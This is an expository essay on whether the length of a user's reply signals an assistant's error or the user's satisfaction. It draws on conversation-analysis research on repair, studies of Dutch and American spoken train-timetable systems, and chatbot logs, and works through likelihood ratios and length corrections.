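Ann was declining an invitation, but a user whose request was misunderstood has an error to correct. Schegloff calls this correction third-position repair because it comes third, after the original turn and a response based on a misunderstanding of it.

Schegloff found that speakers build these corrections from up to four parts, almost always in the same order. They usually start with "no", which signals that a correction is coming. If the other person mistook the original remark for a complaint and apologized, the speaker may then accept the apology, as in "that's okay". Next, the speaker may reject the misreading, with words like "I'm not criticizing" or "I don't mean that". Finally, the speaker restates what they meant, often starting with "I mean". The restatement may repeat the original more clearly, put it in other words, contrast it with the misreading,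 add details or explain the background.

Correcting a misunderstanding takes more words because the speaker has to remove one meaning and supply another. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Belle is arranging to visit her friend Alice and tells her, "don't prepare anything". Alice agrees and says they'll just have whatever there is. Belle meant something stricter, so she says she doesn't mean that, explains that she and another woman will be spending the day together and going out to lunch, and adds that coffee would be fine but Alice shouldn't bother with anything else. The original instruction was three words long, and the correction is about 60.

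The user who corrected the wedding toast did much the same. They began the correction with "No", used "I meant" to introduce the right occasion, and then gave details about length and jokes. Little of this was courtesy, because a user with no concern for the assistant's feelings would still need to give most of that information to get a usable toast.

The position of these corrections also supports treating longer replies as a sign of trouble. In a radio phone-in about juvenile delinquency, a teenager says that kids in the suburbs don't usually rob for what they take. More than a page of transcript later, the host mentions a kid who robs a store. The teenager immediately explains that he meant school vandalism, like broken windows, not major crimes. The words that caused the misunderstanding were far back in the conversation, but the correction came right after the turn that revealed it.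 To find the assistant turn that went wrong, a developer can usually look at the one just before the correction.

A correction needn't mean that anyone is annoyed. Belle and Alice are friends, and Alice has just said how much she would like to see Belle. Schegloff also points out that the "no" at the start of a correction isn't really a disagreement, because the speaker goes on to work on their own earlier words, not the other person's. This is less of a problem for judging an assistant than it was with refusals, because a toast written for the wrong lunch is wrong even if the user is cheerful about it.

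But speakers can leave out any of the four parts. When a therapist tells a group of teenagers that something is different from last week, one of them takes him to mean the whole group. He corrects her with four words, "No, I mean Al". A listener can also signal a problem with one word, such as "huh?"

Some misunderstandings don't produce a recognizable correction. Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist, Loes, whether she has a calendar. She thinks he wants to look something up and reaches for the one on her desk. He asks, "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?", and she realizes that he wants a calendar of his own. Schegloff stresses that Marty presents this as a further request and not as a correction. The question has nine words and contains no "no" or "I mean", so it would give a program little evidence that Loes had misunderstood him.

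Schegloff worked from individual recordings and doesn't report how long corrections usually are or how many long third turns are corrections. Some of the others will be new requests, which can be long for other reasons. Pillet-Shore says that people tend to give praise simply and directly, but tend to delay, soften or explain criticism and correction. That fits the view that trouble makes replies longer, but she puts requests in the same group as criticism. In one call, Donny tells Marcia that his car has stalled and where he is, says he doesn't know if this is possible, and starts to explain that he has to open up somewhere, without ever asking for help. A user who loved the first toast and wants another for the rehearsal dinner may also have a lot to explain.

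## How people reply when a machine has misunderstood them

Around 2000, researchers studying automated telephone services for train times could tell for certain when the system had misunderstood a caller, because they knew what the caller had said and the system's next question showed what it had recognized. In a recorded conversation between people, an analyst has to infer misunderstandings from the talk itself. The telephone services are long obsolete, but studies of them still provide the most direct test of whether people reply at greater length after something goes wrong.

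Callers also have little reason to protect a timetable computer's feelings, so tact complicates their replies much less than it complicates refusals between friends. If their replies still grow longer after errors, the likelier cause is the work of correcting those errors.

### Two ways to check a destination

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analyzed 120 calls to two Dutch timetable systems. Twenty people made six calls each, asking about journeys the researchers had assigned. The systems often misheard, so they kept checking what they had recognized. In explicit verification, the system asks only whether the information is right, as in "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" In implicit verification, it includes the information in its next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" If Amsterdam is right, the caller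 can simply give a time, which speeds up the call, but if it's wrong, the caller has to reject an assumption in the question.

One caller used four words to ask for a journey from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked what day the caller wanted to travel to Winsum. The caller repeated the journey in a full sentence and added a time, eight o'clock. The system then asked about Utrecht at eight in the morning. The caller's next reply began with "no", gave the evening, the hour and both stations, and ran to 15 words in English translation. Both corrections are third-position repairs of the kind Schegloff described, and each came right after the question that revealed the error.

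Hirschman and Pao (1993), in *The cost of errors in a spoken language system*, found that users detected a misunderstanding in their next turn in over 85% of cases.

Krahmer and colleagues collected 487 verification questions and the replies to them. They excluded 44 in which the caller accepted a wrong result, the system cut the caller off, or the caller raised something unrelated, such as whether a reduction card was valid. Of the remaining 443 questions, 145 contained an error because the system had either misheard the caller or wrongly assumed something the caller hadn't mentioned, for example that the journey was for today. The four researchers labeled the replies themselves and rarely disagreed.

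### Twice as many words

| | Explicit question, correct | Explicit question, wrong | Implicit question, correct | Implicit question, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 211 | 116 | 87 | 29 |
| Average words | 1.68 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 7.12 |
| Caller says nothing | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Contains "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Contains "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
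| Repeats information | 8.5% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Corrects information | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Gives new information | 11.4% | 12.4% | 53.6% | 36.5% |

Replies roughly doubled in length after errors of either kind, as the trouble view predicts. A reward for length would have scored these systems' errors above their successes. But the type of question affected length about as much as the error did. Replies to correct implicit questions averaged 3.21 words, almost as many as replies to wrong explicit ones. A program that applied one cutoff to every reply would partly be detecting which type of question the system had asked. To use length as evidence of an error, a developer would need to know the usual reply length for each type of question.

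Callers used more words after a wrong implicit question, but the share of replies with new information fell from 54% to 37%. Many callers ignored the question and instead repeated and corrected what they had already said. This fits the idea that trouble lengthens replies because repairing it takes information.

Krahmer and colleagues also suggest that people put extra effort into making signs of trouble noticeable, because a conversation can break down if the other party misses one. For instance, callers changed their word order, as in "To Amsterdam I want to travel," in 27% of replies to wrong implicit questions and 1% of replies to correct ones.

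A few callers reacted to an error by saying nothing. One had asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system asked what time they wanted to travel on July 12. When the caller said nothing, the system apologized for not understanding and repeated the question. Only nine of the 443 replies were silent, but silence was more common after errors. A word count would score these replies as zero, lower than a "yes" from a satisfied caller.

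### What a length cutoff catches

Krahmer and colleagues compared possible warning signs by calculating the precision and recall of each. Precision is the share of replies with the sign that followed an error, and recall is the share of errors that were followed by a reply with the sign.

| Sign in the reply | Precision, explicit | Recall, explicit | Precision, implicit | Recall, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
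| More than 8 words | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Contains "no" or similar | 1.0 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Lacks "yes" or similar | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Unusual word order | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Repeats information | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Corrects information | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

After explicit questions, the best sign of an error was a missing "yes". It caught 94% of them, while length caught 10%. A program can check a reply for a short list of words almost as easily as it can count the reply's words, so even a developer limited to surface features had a much better sign than length. This sign was useless after implicit questions, because nobody answers "When do you want to travel?" with "yes".

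These figures can be turned into likelihood ratios, which the researchers didn't calculate. There were 29 wrong implicit questions and 87 correct ones. Three callers in each group said nothing, and the recall figures appear to leave them out, so the calculation uses 26 and 84 spoken replies. For replies of more than eight words:

- long replies after errors: 0.23 × 26 ≈ 6
- all long replies: 6 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 7, so 1 followed a correct question
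- likelihood ratio: (6 ÷ 26) ÷ (1 ÷ 84) ≈ 19

Counting the silent replies as short ones gives 18 instead. Both figures depend on a single false alarm, meaning a long reply that didn't follow an error, and a second would have cut either figure to under 10. Long replies were also rare, and 20 of the 26 errors weren't followed by one.

The same steps for replies that corrected information give:

- corrections after errors: 0.92 × 26 ≈ 24
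- all corrections: 24 ÷ 1.0 = 24, so none followed a correct question
- likelihood ratio: (24 ÷ 26) ÷ (0 ÷ 84), which has no finite value

Eighty-four replies are too few to show that callers never "correct" a system that was right. If they did so 3.6% of the time, a sample of that size would contain no examples about one time in 20. If we take 3.6% as a cautious estimate, the ratio would be about 26, which is higher than the ratio for long replies. Corrections also caught four times as many errors as long replies did.

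The comparison somewhat favors corrections over length, though. To recognize a correction, the researchers had to understand both the question and the reply. And when the system had the right station and time, callers had nothing to correct unless they changed their minds, so false alarms were nearly impossible. The recall is more informative because it shows that callers who spoke almost always corrected the error.

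A lower cutoff would also have made length look more useful. Krahmer and colleagues report that 87% of the replies to correct implicit questions had fewer than six words, and that 94% of replies that short followed correct questions. By those percentages, about 21 of the 26 errors got replies of six words or more, as did about 11 of the 84 correct questions. With this cutoff, the likelihood ratio falls to about 6 but recall rises to about 81%, and a third of the flagged replies would be false alarms. After explicit questions, which people can answer or correct in a word or two, the lower cutoff would still catch only about a fifth of the errors.

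All these samples contain fewer independent cases than their totals, because recognition errors come in runs. Krahmer and colleagues cite Levow's finding that the chance of an error was 16% after a correctly recognized turn but 44% after a misrecognized one. The caller who wanted to reach Reuver, for example, faced three wrong implicit questions in a row. A few bad calls could therefore account for many of the 29.

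Errors were also common, occurring in about one in four of these implicit questions. If only one in 20 had contained an error, half of all replies over eight words would have followed an error-free question, even with a ratio of 19.

Krahmer and colleagues also tested how well the signs worked in combination. They had a program classify each of the 487 replies, including the ones they had set aside earlier, by finding the most similar cases among the rest. Guessing "no error" every time would have been right for 68.2% of replies. The program was right for 96.1% when it used only whether the caller had said "yes" and how much the caller had corrected. Using every feature, including length, raised that to 96.9%, a gain of four replies, so length seems to have added little to the two best signs. However, the program relied on labels that people had assigned by hand. In later work that Krahmer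 and colleagues describe, a program using the speech recognizer's own output detected problems with 90% accuracy.

### "No, thank you" and "No, tonight"

People say "no" to a machine both to correct it and to decline an offer. In *The Dual of Denial*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues used the same calls to compare these two uses in 109 negative answers from seven callers. Of these answers, 68 followed a question that contained an error, such as the wrong station, and 41 followed a question without one, such as "Do you want me to repeat the connection?"

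Callers gave a bare "no" to 44% of the harmless questions and 16% of the mistaken ones. When they said more, they used an average of 2.61 words besides "no" after harmless questions and 5.42 after mistaken ones. So longer replies suggested trouble here too, although 11 of the 29 bare noes followed a mistaken question.

After an error, callers usually added the right station or time, whereas after a harmless question they mostly added a polite phrase such as "thank you". Ann used extra words to soften her refusal of coffee, but these callers were polite mostly when the call was going well. These polite phrases made the untroubled replies longer, which narrowed the gap in length between the two kinds of reply.

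One caller gave two short replies like those in the wedding toast example. When the system asked whether it should repeat the connection, the caller said "nee dankuwel", or "no, thank you". When it asked the caller to confirm a journey for that afternoon, the caller said "nee vanavond", or "no, tonight". Both replies are two words long in the Dutch transcript.

The two noes sounded different, though. The first lasted 185 milliseconds and ran straight into the thanks. The second lasted 441 milliseconds, rose at the end, and came before a pause of about three-quarters of a second. Krahmer and colleagues then cut 40 noes out of longer answers and played them to 25 Dutch speakers, who judged whether the caller was signaling a problem. A clear majority judged 32 of the noes correctly and one incorrectly, with no clear result for the other seven. A single word could therefore reveal an error through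 the way it was spoken, which a written transcript wouldn't show.

### Longer in seconds, not always in words

A spoken reply can be long because it has many words or because the speaker takes a long time to say a few. In *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts studied 152 conversations between 39 students and TOOT, an American telephone system for train information. They labeled 672 of the 2,328 user turns as corrections of an earlier failure. On average, a speaker's corrections lasted 1.16 seconds longer than the same speaker's other turns, a large difference given that the average turn lasted 1.92 seconds.

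They also sorted the corrections by content and illustrated the types with possible corrections of an eight-word request, "I want to go to Boston on Sunday."

| Type of correction | Share of the 672 | Example | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | 39% | "I want to go to Boston on Sunday" | 8 |
| Leaves something out | 32% | "I want to go to Boston" | 6 |
| Rephrases it | 19% | "To Boston on Sunday" | 4 |
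| Adds something | 8% | "To Boston on Sunday at 8 p.m." | 7 |
| Adds one thing and leaves out another | 2% | "I want to arrive Sunday at 8 p.m." | 8 |

None of the examples has more words than the original request, not even those that add a time. Only about one correction in ten added any information. Unlike Belle, who explained her plans for the whole day, TOOT's users mostly repeated themselves or said less.

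Corrections could still take longer than other turns, partly because the other turns included one-word answers to yes-or-no questions. A correction can be longer than the average turn without being longer than the turn it corrects. The way people spoke may also have added time. Litman and colleagues judged that 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns sounded hyperarticulated, meaning slow, loud and over-careful, as when people talk to someone who hasn't heard them. But the measured speaking rate didn't differ significantly, so slow speech may explain only part of the extra time. They didn't compare the average number of words in corrections and other turns, so the 1.16 seconds can't be converted into a difference in reply length.

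They did check whether people used more words with each further attempt to correct the same error. The correlation between a correction's word count and its distance from the original error was only 0.11 or 0.12, depending on how they measured distance, so distance accounts for a little over 1% of the variation in word count.

Duration still helped detect corrections. Litman and colleagues trained a program to find rules for detecting them, and its most important rule applied to turns that lasted at least 3.9 seconds, contained a limited amount of silence, and followed a turn that the system had recognized with low confidence. Of the 163 turns that fit the rule, 153 were corrections. But these were only 23% of all corrections, the same recall that Krahmer and colleagues found for replies of more than eight words after implicit questions.

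The wording of the system's message also affected what people said next. When TOOT couldn't recognize a turn, it asked the user to repeat it. Users did so in 59% of the corrections that followed, and left something out in only 7%. When TOOT recognized a turn incorrectly and carried on, users left something out of 40% of their corrections. They often had no need to repeat the parts that TOOT had got right.

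Users also rated their satisfaction with three versions of the system, on a scale with a maximum of 40:

| Version of TOOT | Corrections per task | Turns per task | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System leads and verifies explicitly | 1.3 | 13.4 | 31.25 |
| System and user share the lead, with implicit verification | 4.6 | 11.7 | 24 |
| User leads, with no verification | 7.1 | 16.2 | 22.1 |

The more corrections a version needed, the less people liked it. This can't show how much the corrections themselves mattered, because there were only three versions and they also differed in who led the conversation. But it does link correcting a machine with dissatisfaction, which the Dutch studies didn't measure. Conversation length was a poorer guide, since the version with the shortest conversations wasn't the best liked.

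### Beyond timetables

Longer turns after a failure aren't limited to train information systems. Lohse, Wrede and Schillingmann (2013), in *Enabling robots to make use of the structure of human actions*, found that people produced more and longer utterances when a robot failed to understand them. The cause may differ, however. A caller knows what to correct when a timetable system asks about the wrong town, but someone who gets no reaction from a robot may keep adding details to an instruction, waiting after each one.

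The callers also knew where they wanted to go, so they could recognize a wrong station at once and correct it in a word, unlike the tenant who asks an assistant about a deposit. Krahmer and colleagues studied only errors that conflicted with what the caller intended, and left open whether people react differently to problems that don't call for a correction.

The Dutch callers had journeys to complete for the researchers, so they had a reason to keep correcting the system. If many ordinary callers hung up after an error, the likelihood ratio would be lower.

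Above all, satisfied callers had very little to say. Replies to correct questions averaged two or three words, and nine words counted as long. Once the train system had understood "Reuver", the caller could only go on to the next question, whereas someone happy with a wedding toast can praise a line, ask for a second version or describe the guests.

People talked more freely to AdApt, a Swedish system for finding apartments in Stockholm. In *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus*, Bell and Gustafson studied 50 conversations between 33 users and a partly simulated version of the system that understood most of what users said. They found feedback on the system's previous turn in 18% of users' utterances, and 65% of that feedback was positive. Individual users gave feedback in anywhere from none to 70% of their turns.

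The feedback usually opened a longer turn that asked for something else, and only 6% of it came in a turn of its own. In an earlier system by the same group, where users had to press a button to talk, the figure was 89%. The button probably encouraged people to say one thing at a time, so "that's good" could be a complete reply in that system but the start of a longer one in AdApt. When AdApt told one user that a building dated from 1680, the user agreed that it was very old and asked how old another one was. That satisfied reply has 15 words in translation, as many as the Reuver caller's correction.

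## The case that length alone has no fixed meaning

If length has no fixed meaning, coincidences like the two 15-word replies from AdApt and the Dutch train system should be common. We can learn nothing from a reply's length until we know what the person was doing with the reply and how many words the previous turn called for. Fifteen words is a long answer to "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" but a very short one to "What's your sister like?"

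This view is harder to refute than its rivals because it lets the likelihood ratio vary across settings. It would be weakened if the ratio stayed on the same side of 1 across products, tasks and types of question. Supporting it would require evidence that replies reflecting trouble are often short and replies reflecting satisfaction are often long, and ideally that the ratio is above 1 in some settings and below 1 in others.

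### Trouble in one word

In other-initiated repair, a listener signals a problem with what someone just said and leaves that person to fix it, as when a user asks an assistant "Which file?" This usually takes fewer words than a third-position repair such as "No, I meant the other file".

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal conversations between families and friends in 12 languages, including Lao, Russian and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of recordings, they found 2,053 signals that someone had trouble hearing or understanding, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three basic forms appeared in every language and together made up about 92% of cases.

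| Form | What the listener does | Example | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | Signals a problem without saying where it is | "Huh?" | 3.7 |
| Restricted request | Asks about one part of what was said | "Who?" | 10.4 |
| Restricted offer | Suggests an interpretation for the speaker to confirm | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 |

Even the longest form averages about 13 characters, the length of "I'm delighted". A program that flagged replies of more than eight words would miss nearly all of them.

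The phrases listeners use to signal trouble also get longer as the listener understands more. Someone who says "Huh?" may have caught nothing, while someone who asks "She had a boy?" has probably understood nearly everything and needs only a "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that the speaker's fix became shorter, relative to the original turn, as the listener's signal became more specific. A program that treated more words as a sign of more trouble would tend to rank these signals in the wrong order.

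Users of an assistant may not say "Huh?" very often. In the researchers' model, a listener had a 39% chance of choosing an open request such as this in ordinary conditions. The chance rose to between 76% and 78% with noise, overlapping speech or a listener busy with something else, and fell to 9% when the problem was in an answer to a question. Most assistant turns are answers, so "Who?" and "Which one?" are probably more relevant, but a length cutoff would miss those too.

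People who ask for repair aren't necessarily dissatisfied, either. Friends who do it every minute or two usually aren't annoyed with each other. When a user asks "Which one?", a sentence in the assistant's answer was unclear, but the rest may have been excellent.

### Acknowledging, keeping quiet and leaving

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) sorted messages in chatbot logs by what each one did in the conversation. They counted acknowledgements such as "I see" as explicit signs of understanding. A user who writes "I see" may well have understood the answer but could still think it useless.

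People also use brief responses to avoid a subject. *Communication in Primary Healthcare* (Barnes and Woods, 2024) reviews 177 studies of recorded conversations between patients and doctors or nurses. In one Danish study, when patients with several long-term illnesses raised an emotional concern, most doctors responded minimally and returned to the medical checklist. A user who writes "ok" to an assistant may be content, or may have given up on getting a better answer.

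The meaning of silence depends on the turn before it. Barnes and Woods report that British patients typically said nothing when a doctor gave a diagnosis, unless the doctor sounded unsure or contradicted the patient's own idea of what was wrong. In American consultations, doctors recommending a treatment routinely needed the patient to agree aloud, so a silent patient was withholding agreement. In a Chinese consultation, a doctor told a mother that her child had been taking too few antibiotic tablets. The mother was silent for two seconds and then said she would prefer an intravenous infusion.

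Some dissatisfied users never reply. *Mm, Wat?* (2025) cites a study in which people disengaged from robots that were slow to resolve communication problems. Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of sessions from repeat users of the chatbot service WildChat began with the user correcting or rephrasing an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. These users had abandoned one conversation and started another to get a better answer. The evidence of trouble is in the opening message of the new conversation, which isn't counted when a program measures only replies to assistant turns.

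### Long replies without trouble

The form of a doctor's opening question affects how much patients say. In an American study that Barnes and Woods describe, patients asked "What can I do for you today?" gave longer accounts of their problem than those asked "Sore throat, huh?", and rated the doctor's communication more highly after the visit. In Korea, doctors most often asked where it hurt, and patients' accounts were shorter.

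The American result is weak evidence that long replies show satisfaction, because the patients gave their long answers at the start of the visit, before the doctor had done much to please or displease them. They said more because the question invited them to, and they may have given better ratings because they like doctors who ask such questions. An assistant that says "Tell me about the couple" before writing a toast will also get a long reply, whatever the user thinks of it so far.

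Some long answers reflect neither satisfaction nor trouble with the previous turn. Barnes and Woods describe a woman with severe hip pain whose doctor asks whether she has taken anything for it. She begins with "no", changes it to "well yeah", and then explains which treatments have failed. Nothing is wrong with the doctor's question. The longer answer helps her show that she tried to cope before taking up an appointment.

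A user's longest replies to an assistant may contain very little of the user's own writing. One user might write "Perfect, now do the same for this one" and paste in a 600-word letter, while another writes "Still broken" and pastes in a 600-word error log. The replies differ by only six words, but the first follows a success and the second a failure.

Short replies can be just as hard to tell apart by length alone. In examples from Shaikh and colleagues, a user who responds to a story with "Can you make it longer?" (five words) is building on the assistant's answer, while one who responds with "Just give me the story, nothing else" (seven words) is correcting it. Classifying replies this way takes judgement, though. The researchers who labeled a sample of these conversations by hand often disagreed at first about whether a question asked for clarification or for something further. After they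 discussed and relabeled the sample, their agreement reached an average kappa of 0.71.

### Slow acceptances and conditional answers

The case that length shows trouble relies partly on the finding that people delay, hedge and explain more when they refuse than when they accept. Two studies suggest that this difference depends on the situation.

In *When delayed responses are productive*, Stokoe, Huma and colleagues (2019) examined British and American recordings of mediators, salespeople, police negotiators and emergency call handlers. They focused on conversations in which one person had been resisting the other's proposal, and found that a delay could come before that person finally accepted it. They suggest that the pause separates the acceptance from the proposal the person had already dismissed, which lets the person change their mind without losing too much face.

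Kendrick and Torreira had already found reluctant acceptances in the format usually used for refusals. The new element here is the earlier resistance, which an analyst can't see in a single pair of turns. A user who has rejected three drafts and then writes a slow, heavily qualified "all right, I suppose the second one could work" is closer to satisfaction than before. Stokoe and colleagues studied delay rather than length, and they show that such acceptances occur but not how common they are.

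Robinson (2020), in *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context*, questions whether "no" is the awkward, or dispreferred, answer. He collected 249 positively worded yes-or-no questions from videotaped conversations, all asked by speakers who were seeking information and didn't seem to know the answer. He argues that these questions get three types of answer: an unconditional yes, an unconditional no, and a conditional answer. A plain "no" may be no more dispreferred than a plain "yes", judging by how long people took to answer, where they looked and what they did just before speaking. The conditional answers may be the dispreferred ones.

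If an assistant writing the wedding toast asks "Is the lunch indoors?", "no" is a good answer. A user who writes "It depends, we've booked the terrace but there's a room if it rains" needs 13 words because neither yes nor no would be accurate. That reply is some evidence that the question didn't fit the situation, but it doesn't suggest that the user objects. Robinson's measures concern hesitation, so the link to length is an inference from the fact that a conditional answer usually has to state its condition.

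The wording of the question still matters. In a companion paper, *One Type of Polar, Information-Seeking Question and Its Stance of Probability* (2020), Robinson argues that a speaker who asks such a question in a positive form treats "yes" as the likelier answer. He also found that this affects how people construct some of their responses. So people may answer "no" differently when the question leads them towards "yes", even if the asker has no stake in the answer.

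### An invented example with two products

Suppose a company has 1,000 user replies to its task assistant and 1,000 to its social chatbot, and 200 in each set follow a bad turn. Users of the task assistant write long replies mainly to explain what went wrong, while users of the chatbot write them mainly when they are enjoying themselves and become curt when they are bored.

| | Task assistant | Social chatbot | Both together |
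|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies after bad turns | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |
| Long replies after good turns | 160 of 800 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 480 of 1,600 (30%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| Chance that a long reply followed a bad turn | 43% | 9% | 24% |

In both products, 20% of replies follow a bad turn. A long reply more than doubles that chance in the task assistant and more than halves it in the social chatbot. In the pooled data, a long reply raises the chance by only four points, so an analyst who looked only at that figure might wrongly conclude that length is a weak sign of trouble in both products and hardly worth measuring.

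The pooled ratio also depends on how much data each product supplies. If the task assistant supplied 5 of every 13 replies, the ratio would be 1. If it supplied one in five, the ratio would be about 0.67, and long replies would seem to be evidence of satisfaction. An advertising campaign that brought the chatbot more users could therefore reverse the apparent meaning of a long reply, even if every user behaved as before.

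The Dutch train calls fit this pattern for task assistants, but the evidence from social chat is mixed. No one has yet measured both kinds of product in the same way and shown a clear reversal.

The Dutch calls are also evidence that length can be informative, because within each type of question longer replies pointed to errors. This suggests that a developer should correct for the expected length of a reply before giving up on length as a signal.

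### Correcting for expected length

The general idea is to replace the raw word count with the difference between what the user wrote and what we would have expected:

excess length = words in the reply − words expected from this user after this kind of turn

The expected length can be based on the user's own average. A 30-word reply is long for someone who normally writes six words and short for someone who normally writes 60. But the average includes replies to bad turns. If a user has sent four 30-word corrections and one five-word thank-you, their average is 25 words, and each correction is only five words above it. If the assistant kept failing in the same way and the user kept sending similar corrections, that difference would shrink towards zero. New users have no average, and people who use an assistant for both recipes and legal letters may not have a meaningful one.

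Another way is to compare the reply with other replies to the same type of question. This works fairly well on the figures from the Dutch calls, where it makes the two types of question roughly comparable. Dividing each group's average length by the overall average for its type of question gives about 0.73 and 0.77 when the system was right, and 1.5 and 1.7 when it was wrong.

However, this correction can hide bad questions. Suppose an assistant often asks "Could you say more about the scope?" and users regularly write 50 words trying to work out what it means. The expected length for that question would be 50 words, so none of those replies would stand out. The developer also has to decide what counts as a type of turn. A timetable system has only a few types, while an assistant may end a turn with three questions, an offer or nothing that calls for a reply.

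Finally, a developer can remove pasted text before counting. The 600-word letter would then no longer be mistaken for a long reply, since only eight words of the user's own would remain. But the other reply would be cut to "Still broken", without the error log that explains the failure. Software may recognize a block of code, but an email that the user wrote last week and pasted in today looks much like one typed on the spot.

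Even a developer who made all three corrections perfectly could not use length to distinguish the two replies to the wedding toast. Both replies have 24 words, follow the same assistant turn and contain no pasted text, and they could come from the same user. Their excess length would then be the same.

### Whether more data would help

A developer comparing two versions of an assistant might accept all this and still want to use length, since the comparison doesn't require being right about every reply. With millions of replies, errors in both directions should cancel out, and even a weak signal could show which version is better.

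A larger sample reduces random error. If about 30% of replies are long, a sample of a million gives that share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But collecting more replies doesn't remove an error that pushes the result in the same direction every time.

The invented task assistant can show the difference. Long replies make up 28% of its total. If a new version cuts bad turns from 20% to 15%, that share falls to 26%, and a developer who knows that long replies mean trouble in this product would correctly see an improvement. Now suppose the new version also ends one answer in ten with an open question, and that users reply at length to 70% of those, whether the answer was good or bad. The share of long replies becomes:

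0.9 × 26% + 0.1 × 70% = 30.4%

The better version now appears worse. With a million replies, the developer can be almost certain that the increase from 28% is real, but will still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Assigning users to the two versions at random would balance the users and their tasks, but it wouldn't solve this problem because the extra questions are part of the new version. Similarly, when Hardy and colleagues removed their chatbot's questions, they got longer replies but slightly lower ratings.

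The argument from large numbers works better when both versions contain the same kinds of questions in the same places, because the bias is then about the same in both and mostly cancels in the comparison. The developer still has to know whether longer replies signal satisfaction or trouble in that product, and can learn this only by checking a sample of replies against some other measure of quality. The comparison can also mislead if one version drives away more of its dissatisfied users before they reply, because their long complaints will be missing from its data however many replies the developer collects.

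## Whether findings from speech hold for typed messages to an assistant

The best evidence that trouble makes replies longer comes from people speaking aloud, to friends or to an automated train timetable service. A developer's logs hold mostly typed messages to a machine, and the three views have different implications for how to read their length. If trouble makes people reply at length out of tact, the effect should fade when there is nobody to offend, but it should persist if they do so because correcting a mistake takes information. On the satisfaction view, a long reply should count for more in writing, because typing takes more effort than speaking. If length has no fixed meaning, the medium is another thing that can change what it means.

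Typing to an assistant differs from spoken conversation between people in both medium and partner. Texting between friends differs only in medium, and the Dutch callers' conversations differed only in partner.

| On the telephone | In a chat window | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| People overlap and interrupt | Each message arrives whole | A user can't cut in with an early "no" |
| The other person hears hesitations | An "um" appears only if the user types it | Most hesitation leaves no trace |
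| Speakers correct themselves aloud | Writers edit before sending | The log has only the final version |
| People say every word themselves | Users can paste or attach material | The word count may include someone else's words |
| A second of silence is noticeable | The user can answer tomorrow | A late reply needn't be a reluctant one |
| The other person may take offence | Users may not think there is anyone to offend | Hedges and reasons have less of a job to do |

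### Refusing by text message

In *Dispreferred responses when texting*, Johanna Rendle-Short examined how people replied to requests and invitations in 329 texting interactions. Replies that took more than a minute were much more likely to be a "no" than a "yes" (p < .001). In telephone calls, Kendrick and Torreira found that refusals began to stand out after about 0.7 seconds. Delay is therefore associated with refusal in texting as well as in speech, but the delay is more than 80 times longer.

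Some of that minute may be spent typing. Analysts of speech measure the delay before the first word of a response, but a text message arrives only after the writer has finished it. At 40 words a minute, Ann's 30-word refusal of coffee would take 45 seconds to type, and her four-word acceptance would take 6. If texted refusals are longer than acceptances, they will also arrive later, even from people who never hesitate, so the delay alone doesn't show how much of it was typing and how much was reluctance.

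A delay before a reply to an assistant is even harder to interpret. When someone texts an invitation, both people know the sender is waiting for an answer. An assistant's user has no such pressure and often has a lot to read first. Suppose the wedding toast came with suggestions for delivering it, 400 words in all, and the user reads 240 words a minute. Reading takes 100 seconds and typing either of the 24-word replies takes another 36, so the delighted user and the misunderstood one both take more than two minutes to respond. A programmer who tests the assistant's code before writing "works, thanks" may take an hour.

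### Corrections in writing

Findings about repair in speech apply to typed messages better than findings about delay do. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, compared one-to-one Facebook chat with spoken conversation and found that people repair problems in both. They describe online chat as an adaptation of spoken conversation and warn against assuming that the two are different.

They also distinguish visible repair, which both people can see, from message construction repair, the changes a writer makes before sending. When Ann turned down coffee, Bella could hear her hesitate and repeat the word "and". In a chat window, Ann could have deleted the repetition, or deleted the whole explanation and sent six words. Editing can also make a message longer, as when a user rereads a complaint and adds a detail needed to fix the problem. Reply length in a log therefore measures the message the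 user sent, which may differ a good deal from what they first wrote.

Typed corrections to an assistant can closely resemble the ones Schegloff found in recordings. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives eight examples of undergraduates correcting ChatGPT after it misread their request. Five begin with "no" and three with "i mean" or "i meant". The corrections range from 5 to 19 words and average 14. One student, who had evidently asked for code, wrote "no i mean without using boolean".

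These corrections are also barer than the spoken ones. The students use at most two of Schegloff's four parts, the "no" and the restatement, and none of them softens the correction. They keep the information that ChatGPT needs. The examples can't show how common this form is, because the researchers chose them to illustrate a category they describe partly by its opening words.

The students' thank-yous were short and often came at the end of a successful exchange, while their corrections were longer and followed failures. This pattern fits the view that longer replies signal trouble. But a pleased student who wanted more work done would fall into neither category and could write a message of any length.

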